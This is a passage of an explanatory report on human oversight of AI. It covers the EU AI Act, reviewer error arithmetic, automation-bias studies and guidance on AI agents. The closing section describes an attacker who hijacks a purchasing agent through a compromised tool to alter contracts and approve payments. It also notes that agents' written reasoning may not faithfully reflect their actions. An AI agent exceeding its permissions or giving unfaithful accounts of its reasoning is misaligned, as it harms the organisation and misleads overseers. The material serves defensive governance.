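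The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection if many countries adopt it.

### Where the person stands in the chain of causes

Baum and Laux's comparison with a gate and a switch distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by cause and effect, although the terms suggest positions in space. One can tell the two apart by asking what happens when the caseworker goes to lunch. The housing tool's flagged claims wait for her, while the unflagged ones go to payment without her. A compulsory sign-off would also hold up the process until she returned, so it puts her in the loop even if signing off is purely routine.

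How people can intervene depends on the process, even within a single system. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver can still influence the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. For systems that act this fast, limits set in advance may be the only useful form of human control. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override.

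One person often has both roles, and they can conflict. If the office judges a caseworker by the number of claims she clears, she has a reason not to question the tool that helps her clear them. Using the tool for a long time can also make her judgment less independent. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are dangerous has gradually come to match the output of the warning system she oversees, so even when she overrides the system, she relies partly on what she learned from using it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, such as the analyst who reviews the housing office's weekly figures. They also suggest designing the software to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

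### Can supervision protect better than a sign-off?

Baum and Laux argue that well-prepared supervision from outside the process may protect people better than a perfunctory approval of every case. AESIA, by contrast, usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk systems, even at high volumes, because the effects on people's rights can be hard to reverse. In its aid-granting example, an official validates every amount. Under that advice, the housing tool should not send unflagged claims straight to payment.

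This disagreement is partly about what "on the loop" means. AESIA uses the term for intervention after the system has acted, while Baum and Laux also apply it to a supervisor who can veto a decision before it takes effect. If the office held payments overnight, a supervisor could cancel them before they went out, which would resolve much of AESIA's concern about irreversible harm.

The remaining question is how to use limited staff time. Suppose the office has one caseworker for seven hours a day, and the tool makes about eight errors in each day's 200 claims. If she has to sign off every claim, she has about two minutes for each. If the tool's results instead take effect the next morning unless she intervenes, she could spend fifteen minutes on each of 28 claims and find nine in ten of the errors in them.

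If she picks the 28 claims at random, she will find only about one of the eight errors. A two-minute sign-off would find more errors if it caught over 13 percent of them, which is not a demanding target. But if she checks all ten flagged claims and 18 others, she will find between five and six errors, because six of the eight are needless flags. The sign-off would have to catch about 70 percent of errors to match that, which seems optimistic at two minutes a claim.

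The argument therefore holds in this case, but only because the supervisor knows where to look and can act in time. It also holds mainly for one kind of error. She would catch only about one in twelve of the faulty claims that the tool fails to flag, and even a hasty look at every claim might do better. Baum and Laux also compare a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other. A careful fifteen-minute review of every claim would work better than either, but it would take 50 hours of work a day and leave the office little reason to have the tool.

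### Stopping safely

The fifth ability in Article 14 is to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The designer has to decide what that state is, and shutting everything off is not always safest. AESIA's other example is a smart insulin pump. Cutting off the insulin could seriously harm the patient, so a better fallback might be the last dose plan a doctor approved, together with an alarm.

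The housing office has at least three possible fallbacks.

| When the tool stops | Staff time per day | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim goes to payment, with checks later | Little at first | The office pays about six claims a day with faulty papers |
| Every claim waits | Little at first | 200 households a day wait for rent money |
| Caseworkers check every claim before payment | About 50 hours | A growing backlog if there are too few caseworkers |

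For a stop of a day or two, paying first and checking later probably does the least harm, since a missing document is easier to put right than an eviction. Over several weeks the unchecked payments would add up, and the office would need people to do the work. Whatever the office chooses, the software should list the claims that are halfway through when someone presses the button, so that none gets paid twice or disappears.

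Manual checking at 50 hours a day needs about seven caseworkers. If the office has cut its team to two since it bought the tool, they can check 56 claims a day, and the backlog will grow by 144 a day, reaching 720 after a working week. A team leader who knows this will hesitate to press the stop button even when he should. The two remaining caseworkers may also be out of practice, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account of automation in the 1980s. A stop button with no manual process behind it fits Gaube and colleagues' warning that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

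AESIA calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately, alongside a business continuity plan for restoring the service. The office could test its plan by running without the tool for one day every few months, which would also keep the caseworkers' skills fresh and show how long a claim takes by hand. These tests would use up some of the savings that justified the purchase, and managers should count that loss as part of the tool's cost. Cheaper precautions include an agreement to borrow staff from another department, a rule for which claims to handle first, and the ability to return to the previous software version. A partial stop, like the team leader's decision to switch the tool off only for self-employed claimants, needs far fewer people than a full one.

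### A reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, providers cannot avoid these requirements by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the tool advisory. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change, so a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

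Human involvement can still matter indirectly. The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. How people work with a system can help show that its task is one of these. The Commission wants the exemptions to be read narrowly, and they never apply to profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their reliability or economic situation.

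On this reading, software that only detected incomplete forms and sent them back to applicants could be exempt, and so could a tool that showed an official the relevant legal provisions. A tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case would not count as preparatory. The housing tool's check for missing documents might qualify on its own, but the tool also judges whether documents contradict each other, and unflagged claims go to payment, so it is very likely high-risk. Splitting it into two programs would not help the provider, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

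The Commission's position seems right. If having a reviewer exempted a system, Article 14 would no longer apply to it, and the Act would not require the provider to give that reviewer a usable screen or a stop button. Some providers will have to meet the full requirements even though careful people make the decisions, but the simplest tools are exempt.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even then, only the EU's Court of Justice will be able to interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which may include more detail on how to design for oversight.

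### What counts as "effective"

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, but the Act does not specify how much oversight is enough. Article 15 requires the housing tool's maker to declare how accurate the tool is, but not how often a trained caseworker using its screen notices that the tool is wrong. If a regulator thinks the screen is poor and the provider thinks it is adequate, they have no agreed number for judging it. Baum and Laux, whose own definition requires overseers to reduce risks "substantially", acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

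The open wording can be defended because an insulin pump and a benefits tool need different levels of protection, and a single figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. This is a good argument against writing a number into the Act, but the Act could still require each provider to state one for its own product, as it already does for accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents and describe three increasingly demanding forms of success. People may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A provider could at least state which of these it designed for. Measuring the reduction in harm is harder because it requires knowing what would have happened without the overseer, and few offices would run the tool unsupervised to make that comparison.

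AESIA's forced errors offer a more practical measure. Suppose caseworkers find 30 of 40 needless flags planted in a test, or 75 percent. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60 and 86 percent, so the test needs more cases. It also needs correct flags, because a caseworker who rejected every flag would find all 40 planted errors but let every faulty claim through. A caseworker who catches 75 percent would correct an average of between four and five of the six needless flags each day. If she also wrongly rejected one correct flag in ten, she would add 0.4 errors a day, so her review would still remove about four errors a day overall.

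A provider could publish such a figure for trained users, and each deployer could repeat the test with its own staff. People probably pay more attention during a test than in everyday work, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Someone would still have to choose the pass mark, and the housing office could sensibly start with how many wrongly delayed tenants it is willing to defend in public.

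The draft standard prEN 18229-3 may bring more precision. It lists clauses on testing for automation bias, on the time available for a person to react, on overload, and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. A specified reaction time would be particularly useful because an engineer can measure it. For example, if a payment leaves after one minute and the alarm takes two minutes to reach a caseworker, no caseworker can stop the payment before it leaves.

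The standard's scope has changed during drafting. In March 2026, the ISS entry still covered both transparency and human oversight, but StandICT.eu now lists a separate draft for transparency, prEN 18229-2. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), opened for comment on 30 July. The German version followed on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October, according to the record linked from StandICT.eu. On 21 October, the European Parliament's research service reported, drawing partly on European Commission data, that only the quality management standard had been published and the others were still in development. ISO/IEC DIS 42105, an international draft with guidance on human oversight, is also unfinished. Its German consultation closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

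## Assigning overseers, and how many errors they catch

Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how providers design systems for human oversight, and Article 26 covers the people deployers must assign to it. In the European Commission's text, these must be "natural persons", meaning individual human beings, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July 2026 amendment did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

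According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment did relax a broader duty to educate staff, and Article 4 now requires organisations to take measures that support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems. Employers therefore have some latitude over what their staff in general know about AI, but the overseers of a high-risk system must still have the training their task needs.

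### What the office has to provide

In the hypothetical housing office, a competent caseworker can tell from a tenancy agreement and a few bank statements whether a claim is sound, without help from the tool. Her training covers the tool and teaches her that six in ten of its flags are needless. She has authority if she can reject a flag without a manager's approval. Support means enough time, a colleague to consult on hard cases and a replacement when she is ill. If any one of these is missing, the others may achieve little. For example, an expert with full authority but only thirty seconds per claim will mostly agree with the tool.

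The June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, describes oversight as meaningful when people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Article 26 leaves out incentive. The report suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The office could, for example, have a colleague re-check some of each caseworker's findings every month and assess the caseworker on those findings instead of on the number of claims she clears.

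Organisations also have to be able to prove that they assigned an overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart does not show what an overseer has learned about the tool or what she may do without permission. A page for each overseer with those facts and the name of a deputy, kept with the staff rota, would be more useful. The FSB also advises firms to assign monitoring after launch to staff who did not design or develop the system, since they are likely to be more objective.

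In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires government agencies to train operators of high-impact AI well enough to interpret its output and manage its risks. Canada's directive for government departments also requires training, depending on the system's impact level. Under its 2023 wording, staff must complete courses at Level III. At Level IV, the courses must be recurring and the department must be able to verify that staff took them. The American, Canadian and EU texts set no number of overseers or minimum time per case, and the EU's Article 26 expressly preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources.

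### From duties to working hours

An organisation can calculate how many staff it needs from the number of cases, the minutes each case takes and the hours each person has available. The housing tool flags about ten claims a day, and the office audits another ten at random. At fifteen minutes each, these twenty reviews take five hours a day. If a caseworker has seven hours a day for claims and works four days in five after leave, illness and training, the office needs about nine tenths of a full-time post.

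A team that reviews flagged claims needs at least two trained people, because claims would otherwise wait whenever the only one was away. The team leader also needs a deputy with the same authority to switch the tool off. Cover is much more expensive for a service that never closes. A hospital that wants one overseer present at all times has 168 hours a week to fill. Someone on a 35-hour week who is present four fifths of the time covers 28 of them, so the hospital needs six people.

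Staffing for the average day isn't enough either. If flags arrive independently, there will be more than ten on roughly four days in ten, and time for fourteen would be enough on about eleven days in twelve. A change such as the arrival of self-employed claimants could raise the number to forty, which is ten hours of work, and the office should decide beforehand who would do it.

Managers can also do this calculation in reverse, dividing the hours of existing staff by the number of cases to set the time allowed for each one. That can be far less time than a reviewer needs, and people under that kind of pressure find shortcuts. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading. A reviewer who does this removes the human check, although the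 record still shows her name.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a reviewer with plenty of time makes mistakes of her own. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and a share $e$ of them is wrong. The reviewer overturns a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overturning a right one always gives the wrong answer. Of $N$ cases, the number that end up wrong is

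$$N\,[\,e(1-h) + (1-e)f\,]$$

Without her, it would be $Ne$. Her review therefore lowers the total only if

$$eh > (1-e)f$$

In words, the errors she catches must outnumber the correct outputs she wrongly overturns.

If an office receives 200 recommendations a day and 4 percent are wrong, 8 are wrong and 192 are right. A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong ones corrects 4 errors. If she also overturns 2 percent of the right ones, she adds 3.84 new errors, so the total is 7.84 a day instead of 8. At two minutes per recommendation, she works six hours and forty minutes a day and prevents one error about every six days, or one for every forty-plus hours of work. If she wrongly overturned 2.1 percent instead of 2, the office would make slightly fewer errors without her.

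The table shows the same reviewer with better and worse tools.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors a day without review | Errors a day with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 | 13.6 |
| 4 percent | 8 | 7.84 |
| 2 percent | 4 | 5.92 |
| 1 percent | 2 | 4.96 |

The reviewer is useful with the worst tool but more than doubles the errors of the best one, because a better tool leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change. A provider that improves its software can therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the office changes nothing about how it reviews.

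Put more simply, review lowers the total number of errors exactly when more than half of the reviewer's reversals are right. In the example, 4 of her 7.84 reversals a day are right, or 51 percent. An office can test whether the share is above half by having a second caseworker decide a sample of the overturned cases afresh, without knowing which answer came from the tool. If 70 percent of the reversals are right, a sample of about 37 cases would probably be enough to show this. The test takes much less work than finding every error the reviewer missed.

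The office can also use the formula to decide where to put its reviewers. The housing tool's flags are mostly wrong, so almost any caseworker who does better than chance will improve the results by checking them. The tool is wrong on only about two of the 190 claims it doesn't flag. A caseworker reviewing those claims would have to be 94 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one to do more good than harm, so reviewing all of them could easily make the results worse.

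An error count treats all errors as equal, but some do more harm than others. If delaying a tenant's rent money does ten times as much harm as paying a claim with a missing document, the office should give it ten times the weight. A reviewer who slightly increases the number of errors may still reduce the total harm. Review is harder to justify on accuracy alone when a system chooses among many answers, such as amounts of money, because the reviewer can spot a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

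### What people do with wrong advice

Radiologists were among the first professionals to have their responses to software errors carefully measured. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had got wrong. Another 19 readers judged the same images without the software. Readers who used the software detected 21 percent of the cancers it had left unmarked, while the others detected 46 percent. The missing marks apparently reassured readers who might otherwise have looked harder.

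Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 American screening mammograms that radiologists read using computer-aided detection software in ordinary practice with 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, so a technology that most clinics had adopted brought no measurable gain in detection.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all groups graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent. No one graded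 the images without suggestions, so the study cannot show how much of the drop came from the bad advice and how much from difficult images.

Training in AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. Part of the difference may be because good advice helped the comparison group, rather than because the errors misled the first group. The trial does show that 20 hours of training, which is more than many employers will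 offer, did not fully protect the doctors from errors in the advice.

Discrimination is harder for an overseer to notice than a medical error because it rarely shows in a single decision. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance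 on when to override a recommendation.

This is probably the most important experiment for Article 26, since it tested the kind of professionals who will oversee hiring and credit systems under the Act. If people override good and bad advice at the same rate, then $h$ equals $f$, and review adds errors whenever the tool is right more than half the time. The participants may be more careful at work, where real applicants can complain, but they are also likely to have less time.

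Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the United States in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 participants chose between applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral simulated AI, they selected applicants from each racial group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured particular groups, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Participants apparently had no strong preference among the groups until they used the biased AI.

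### Where human review did better

The evidence from public administration is more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. They found no greater deference to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this tendency. Shortly before they took part, a national scandal had revealed that the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert.

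Still, people who treat software like an expert colleague can defer too much to both. A better test is whether real staff notice real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child-welfare hotline where staff used a tool that scored the risk to each child. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores shown to staff were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool.

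Unlike participants in most experiments, the hotline workers had information they could use to contradict the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up records themselves. The housing office's caseworkers read the same documents as the tool, but they can telephone the tenant, and the office should count that call as review time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The table above shows the same pattern. This is a problem for the guidance because organisations usually buy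 a tool only if they believe it is good, so overseers may be added where they make results worse.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require officials to keep discretion over the output, and some require the official's contribution to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues from experiments like those above that people mostly cannot.

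Green's second claim is that these ineffective rules also do harm, because they make it easier to adopt systems that an agency should not use at all. A city that proposed to let a faulty algorithm decide on benefits would meet strong opposition. Much of that opposition would disappear if the city said that a trained official reviewed every result, even though the decisions might be nearly the same. The rules also shift responsibility. When a tenant loses her home, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the result rather than the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

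Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, raise a similar concern about Article 14, which relies on the assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, also accept that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, and that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings.

Green's first claim seems too strong as a generalization. In the hotline study, experienced staff caught real errors, while many of the experiments used online volunteers or invented cases. The net-error condition explains why results differ so much, since the same person can reduce errors with one tool and add them with another. The second claim holds up better because it depends less on the experiments. If a rule counts the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard, regardless of how many errors the reviewer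 catches, an agency can show the public that it has a safeguard whether or not the review works.

The AI Act, which came after Green's survey, avoids part of this problem because a provider cannot use a reviewer to escape the Act's other requirements. But Article 26 still requires only that overseers have the necessary qualities, so a deployer could comply by assigning a well-trained, well-supported person who catches no errors.

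### Can better arrangements answer the criticism?

There is only weak evidence that explanations of an AI's output help reviewers catch its errors. Explanations are the most popular proposal among those who argue that the experiments tested poor interfaces and that better ones would improve reviewers' performance. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered this by 11 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still 9 points lower than without AI, even though some of the highlights were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis.

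*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they see the AI's suggestion, for instance by having them decide first or wait for it. Among 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, participants liked them least, and a manager may turn them off if staff complain.

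A second difficulty directly affects the net-error sum, because overseers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was correct. If the housing tool hides its answer until the caseworker has decided, the office should check whether her extra disagreements are mostly right.

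#### Planted errors

Planted test errors, which Spain's AESIA proposes for test environments, have long been used in other fields. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, partly because people miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) demonstrated this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal work over several months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in one session, where half showed cancer, missed only 12 percent. An office that tests its caseworkers with a batch full of errors will therefore overestimate how many they catch in normal work. Spreading the planted errors thinly gives a more realistic estimate.

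Planted cases may also keep people alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. This was partly because the practice made people more willing to say that a target was there, which also produces false alarms. False alarms are a serious drawback for an overseer of a fairly accurate tool. If the practice raised the share of correct outputs that she overturned from 2 to 4 percent, she would have to catch another 48 percent of the wrong ones to make up for the added mistakes.

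#### Rotation

Rotating caseworkers through manual checking may counter boredom and help them catch more errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced “Complacency”* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it was constant. Later work by the same group found that people monitored the system better after doing the task themselves for a while.

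Breaking up the routine does not always help. The largest test involved almost 1.2 million women in England's breast screening programme, where two readers examine each mammogram. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired when they reached the same images. The readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women, compared with 0.87 percent when both used the same order. Fatigue may never have set in, because the readers were specialists and the median batch had only 35 women.

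Rotation may be more valuable for preserving skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. But an overseer who loses the skill to do the job cannot judge whether the machine does it well, which is a further reason for occasional days without the tool.

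#### Proof before launch

The fourth reply, Green's own proposal, is to demand evidence that the oversight works before a system goes into service. A Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women has shown that this is feasible. An AI sorted mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent without a significant rise in false alarms. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, but the result for patients matters more for a health service deciding whether to adopt it.

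The housing office could run a much smaller test before launch, using past claims whose right answers it knows to compare the tool alone, a caseworker alone, and the two together. A few hundred claims would probably be enough to show that review cut errors from 4 to 2 percent, but showing a cut from 8 to 7.84 errors a day would take several hundred thousand. If an office can't show any benefit with a reasonable sample, it should assume the benefit is small and use the caseworkers' time elsewhere.

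Proof before launch seems the strongest of the four replies, because nobody has to know in advance which interface or rota works. But the evidence goes out of date as staff leave and tools improve. The table above shows that an improved tool alone can reverse the result, so the office would have to repeat the test after major updates.

### Doubts among financial regulators

In 2026, some bank supervisors began to publicly question individual review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. In its June consultation report, the FSB listed the belief "that human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can undermine effective oversight.

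The industry had been telling regulators much the same. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records meetings in late 2025 at which participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, were challenging the concept of the human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member of that advisory group thought errors might become hard to detect as adoption grew, and that firms would therefore need to monitor a system's components in real time. Firms save money if they need fewer reviewers, but the participants' argument is consistent with the experiments.

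The FSB considers case-by-case approval suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. It also describes overseers who set a system's limits and decide how much autonomy it gets. It advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything or override suspiciously often. In one of its case studies, a bank's AI proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. This gives the analysts time to think, whereas nobody could review the more than 80 million signals that the bank's systems monitor every day. Fraud losses fell by over 20 percent in a year, though the FSB does not separate the analysts' contribution from the software's.

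DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises the 12 voluntary practices in the final version of the guidance, which appeared on 15 October 2026. One of them is effective human supervision in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy.

Overall accountability is attractive given Green's criticism, because it puts responsibility on the people who chose the system. British regulators can already sanction a bank's senior managers personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. It is less clear how this applies to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to publish practical guidance on accountability by the end of 2026.

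A manager who must answer for a tool's error rate has good reason to pay for measuring it, and to stop paying for reviews that do not lower it. This is better than blaming a caseworker for a system she did not choose. It does much less for someone whose loan application a bank has just wrongly refused, because the manager may not answer for the mistake until months later, if a regulator notices it at all. The FSB therefore also lists appeals as a form of human oversight. In an appeal, a person reviews a case where somebody already suspects an error, often with new information. Human review is most likely to do more good than harm under these conditions.

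## Overseeing AI agents and general-purpose models

An AI agent plans a series of actions, such as searching records, sending emails or making payments, and carries them out using software tools with limited step-by-step direction. Most of today's agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many systems. Governments designed most monitoring and oversight duties for tools that give one kind of answer to one kind of question, so those duties fit agents less well.

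One reason is speed. An agent that takes one action a second will take 900 in the fifteen minutes that a caseworker in the invented housing office needs to check a claim. Mistakes also accumulate. If each action has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the agent never notices its own errors, it will finish a 40-step task without a mistake only 67 percent of the time.

The other reason is that an agent's purpose is often open-ended. The office's screening tool either flags a claim or doesn't, so the analyst can count the wrong flags. If the office told an agent to "get this claimant's papers in order", the agent could email the claimant, search old files or write to her employer. If it asked her employer for a payslip without her permission, the completed file would count as a success, even though the request had revealed to her boss that she receives housing support. An agent therefore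 needs limits on how it works as well as a target for what it achieves.

### What the guidance on agents asks for

Singapore published its guidance first, on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry press release, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates from May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

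On 1 May, CISA and five other cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint advice (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre hosts the advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which deals mainly with security.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) followed on 4 June with its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Its status is slightly ambiguous. The addendum offers "best practice guidance", but DTA expects federal agencies to apply it together with the main standard, and agencies "must" meet the accountability and oversight criteria in DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle*. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* summarises the parts on permissions and monitoring.

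| | IMDA (Singapore) | Six cybersecurity agencies | DTA (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and identity | Minimum access for the task; a unique, verifiable identity for each agent, linked to a person, department or supervising agent | The same minimum, with a check at every request; systems refuse any agent missing from a central registry | Agents act within defined permissions; agencies monitor authorisations and tool use |
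| Approval | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when the agent behaves unusually | Before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide which ones, never the agent | Human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions |
| Logs | Complete records that nobody can delete, with priority for high-risk actions | Internal steps as well as inputs and outputs; agents cannot write to the logs | Documented records that people can review and audit |
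| Responsibility | Separate duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Policies that define legal accountability and who owns each risk | A human accountable for outcomes, even after many autonomous steps |

A scenario in the cybersecurity agencies' guidance shows why agents need both limited permissions and separate identities. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. If the agent had been able to read contracts but not edit them, the same break-in would have done far less damage. Separate identities help trace an action to a particular agent, whereas if ten agents share one password,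 the log can show only that one of the ten changed a contract.

IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass. For example, an organization that doesn't want its agent to delete files should withhold permission to delete them rather than instruct the agent not to. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

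The advice on logs conflicts on one point, the value of an agent's recorded reasoning. DTA suggests that agencies document this reasoning, for instance by prompting the model to "think step-by-step" and keeping the text. IMDA warns that such text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An investigator should therefore rely on the record of actions and use the reasoning mainly to find leads.

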